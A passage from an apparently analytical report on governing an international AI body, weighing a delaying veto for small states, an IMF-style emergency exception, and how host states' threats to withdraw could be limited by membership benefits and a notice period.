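Host states would find a delaying veto easiest to accept, because the equal-unit chamber could never block a rule for good. Small states may doubt that the power is worth much for the same reason, but they would at least have time to object in public, look for allies and ask for changes.

A delaying veto may be worth more over AI than over most subjects, because it gains value when the first chamber is in a hurry. AI systems change quickly, so a safety rule that arrives six months late may apply to models that developers have already replaced. This argument is an inference from the bargaining model, and nobody has tested it on an AI body.

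Delay helps small states most when large states need the rule urgently and small states do not. In the earlier three-round game, a patient second chamber got 45 per cent of the gain when each round of delay halved the bill's value to the first chamber. The second chamber's share falls to 25 per cent if each round halves the value for both chambers, and to 16 per cent if each round destroys four-fifths of it for both.

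Delay also helps anyone who prefers no rules. A developer that wanted to release a model before a new standard took effect would benefit from every month the equal-unit chamber took to decide. The developer's home government would then have good reason to lobby small states for a delay, even if those states had no objection of their own.

An exception for emergencies would reduce this risk. The IMF's Articles let its Executive Board suspend certain rules for up to a year by an 85 per cent majority. Only the Board of Governors can extend the suspension, for at most two more years, and a simple majority of the Executive Board can end it at any time. An AI body could likewise let an emergency order take effect at once and lapse after 90 days unless the equal-unit chamber approved it, so that small states could not block the order at first but would decide whether it continued.

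#### The threat to leave

Under all four arrangements, a host state has additional power if it can leave. An IMF member can withdraw at any time, with effect from the day the Fund receives its notice, and changing that right requires every member's consent. The United States left the World Health Organization, where each state has one vote, in January 2026. Its stated reasons concerned the handling of COVID-19 and the size of its payments more than the voting system, but its departure shows that a large state may leave despite the disadvantages.

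A state with several leading developers could therefore threaten to quit whenever it expected to lose an important vote. Membership would need to bring benefits that the state could not easily get elsewhere, such as access to foreign markets for models that had passed the body's tests. A notice period of, say, a year would also help, because a government that lost a vote on a new safety rule could not escape the rule by quitting immediately.
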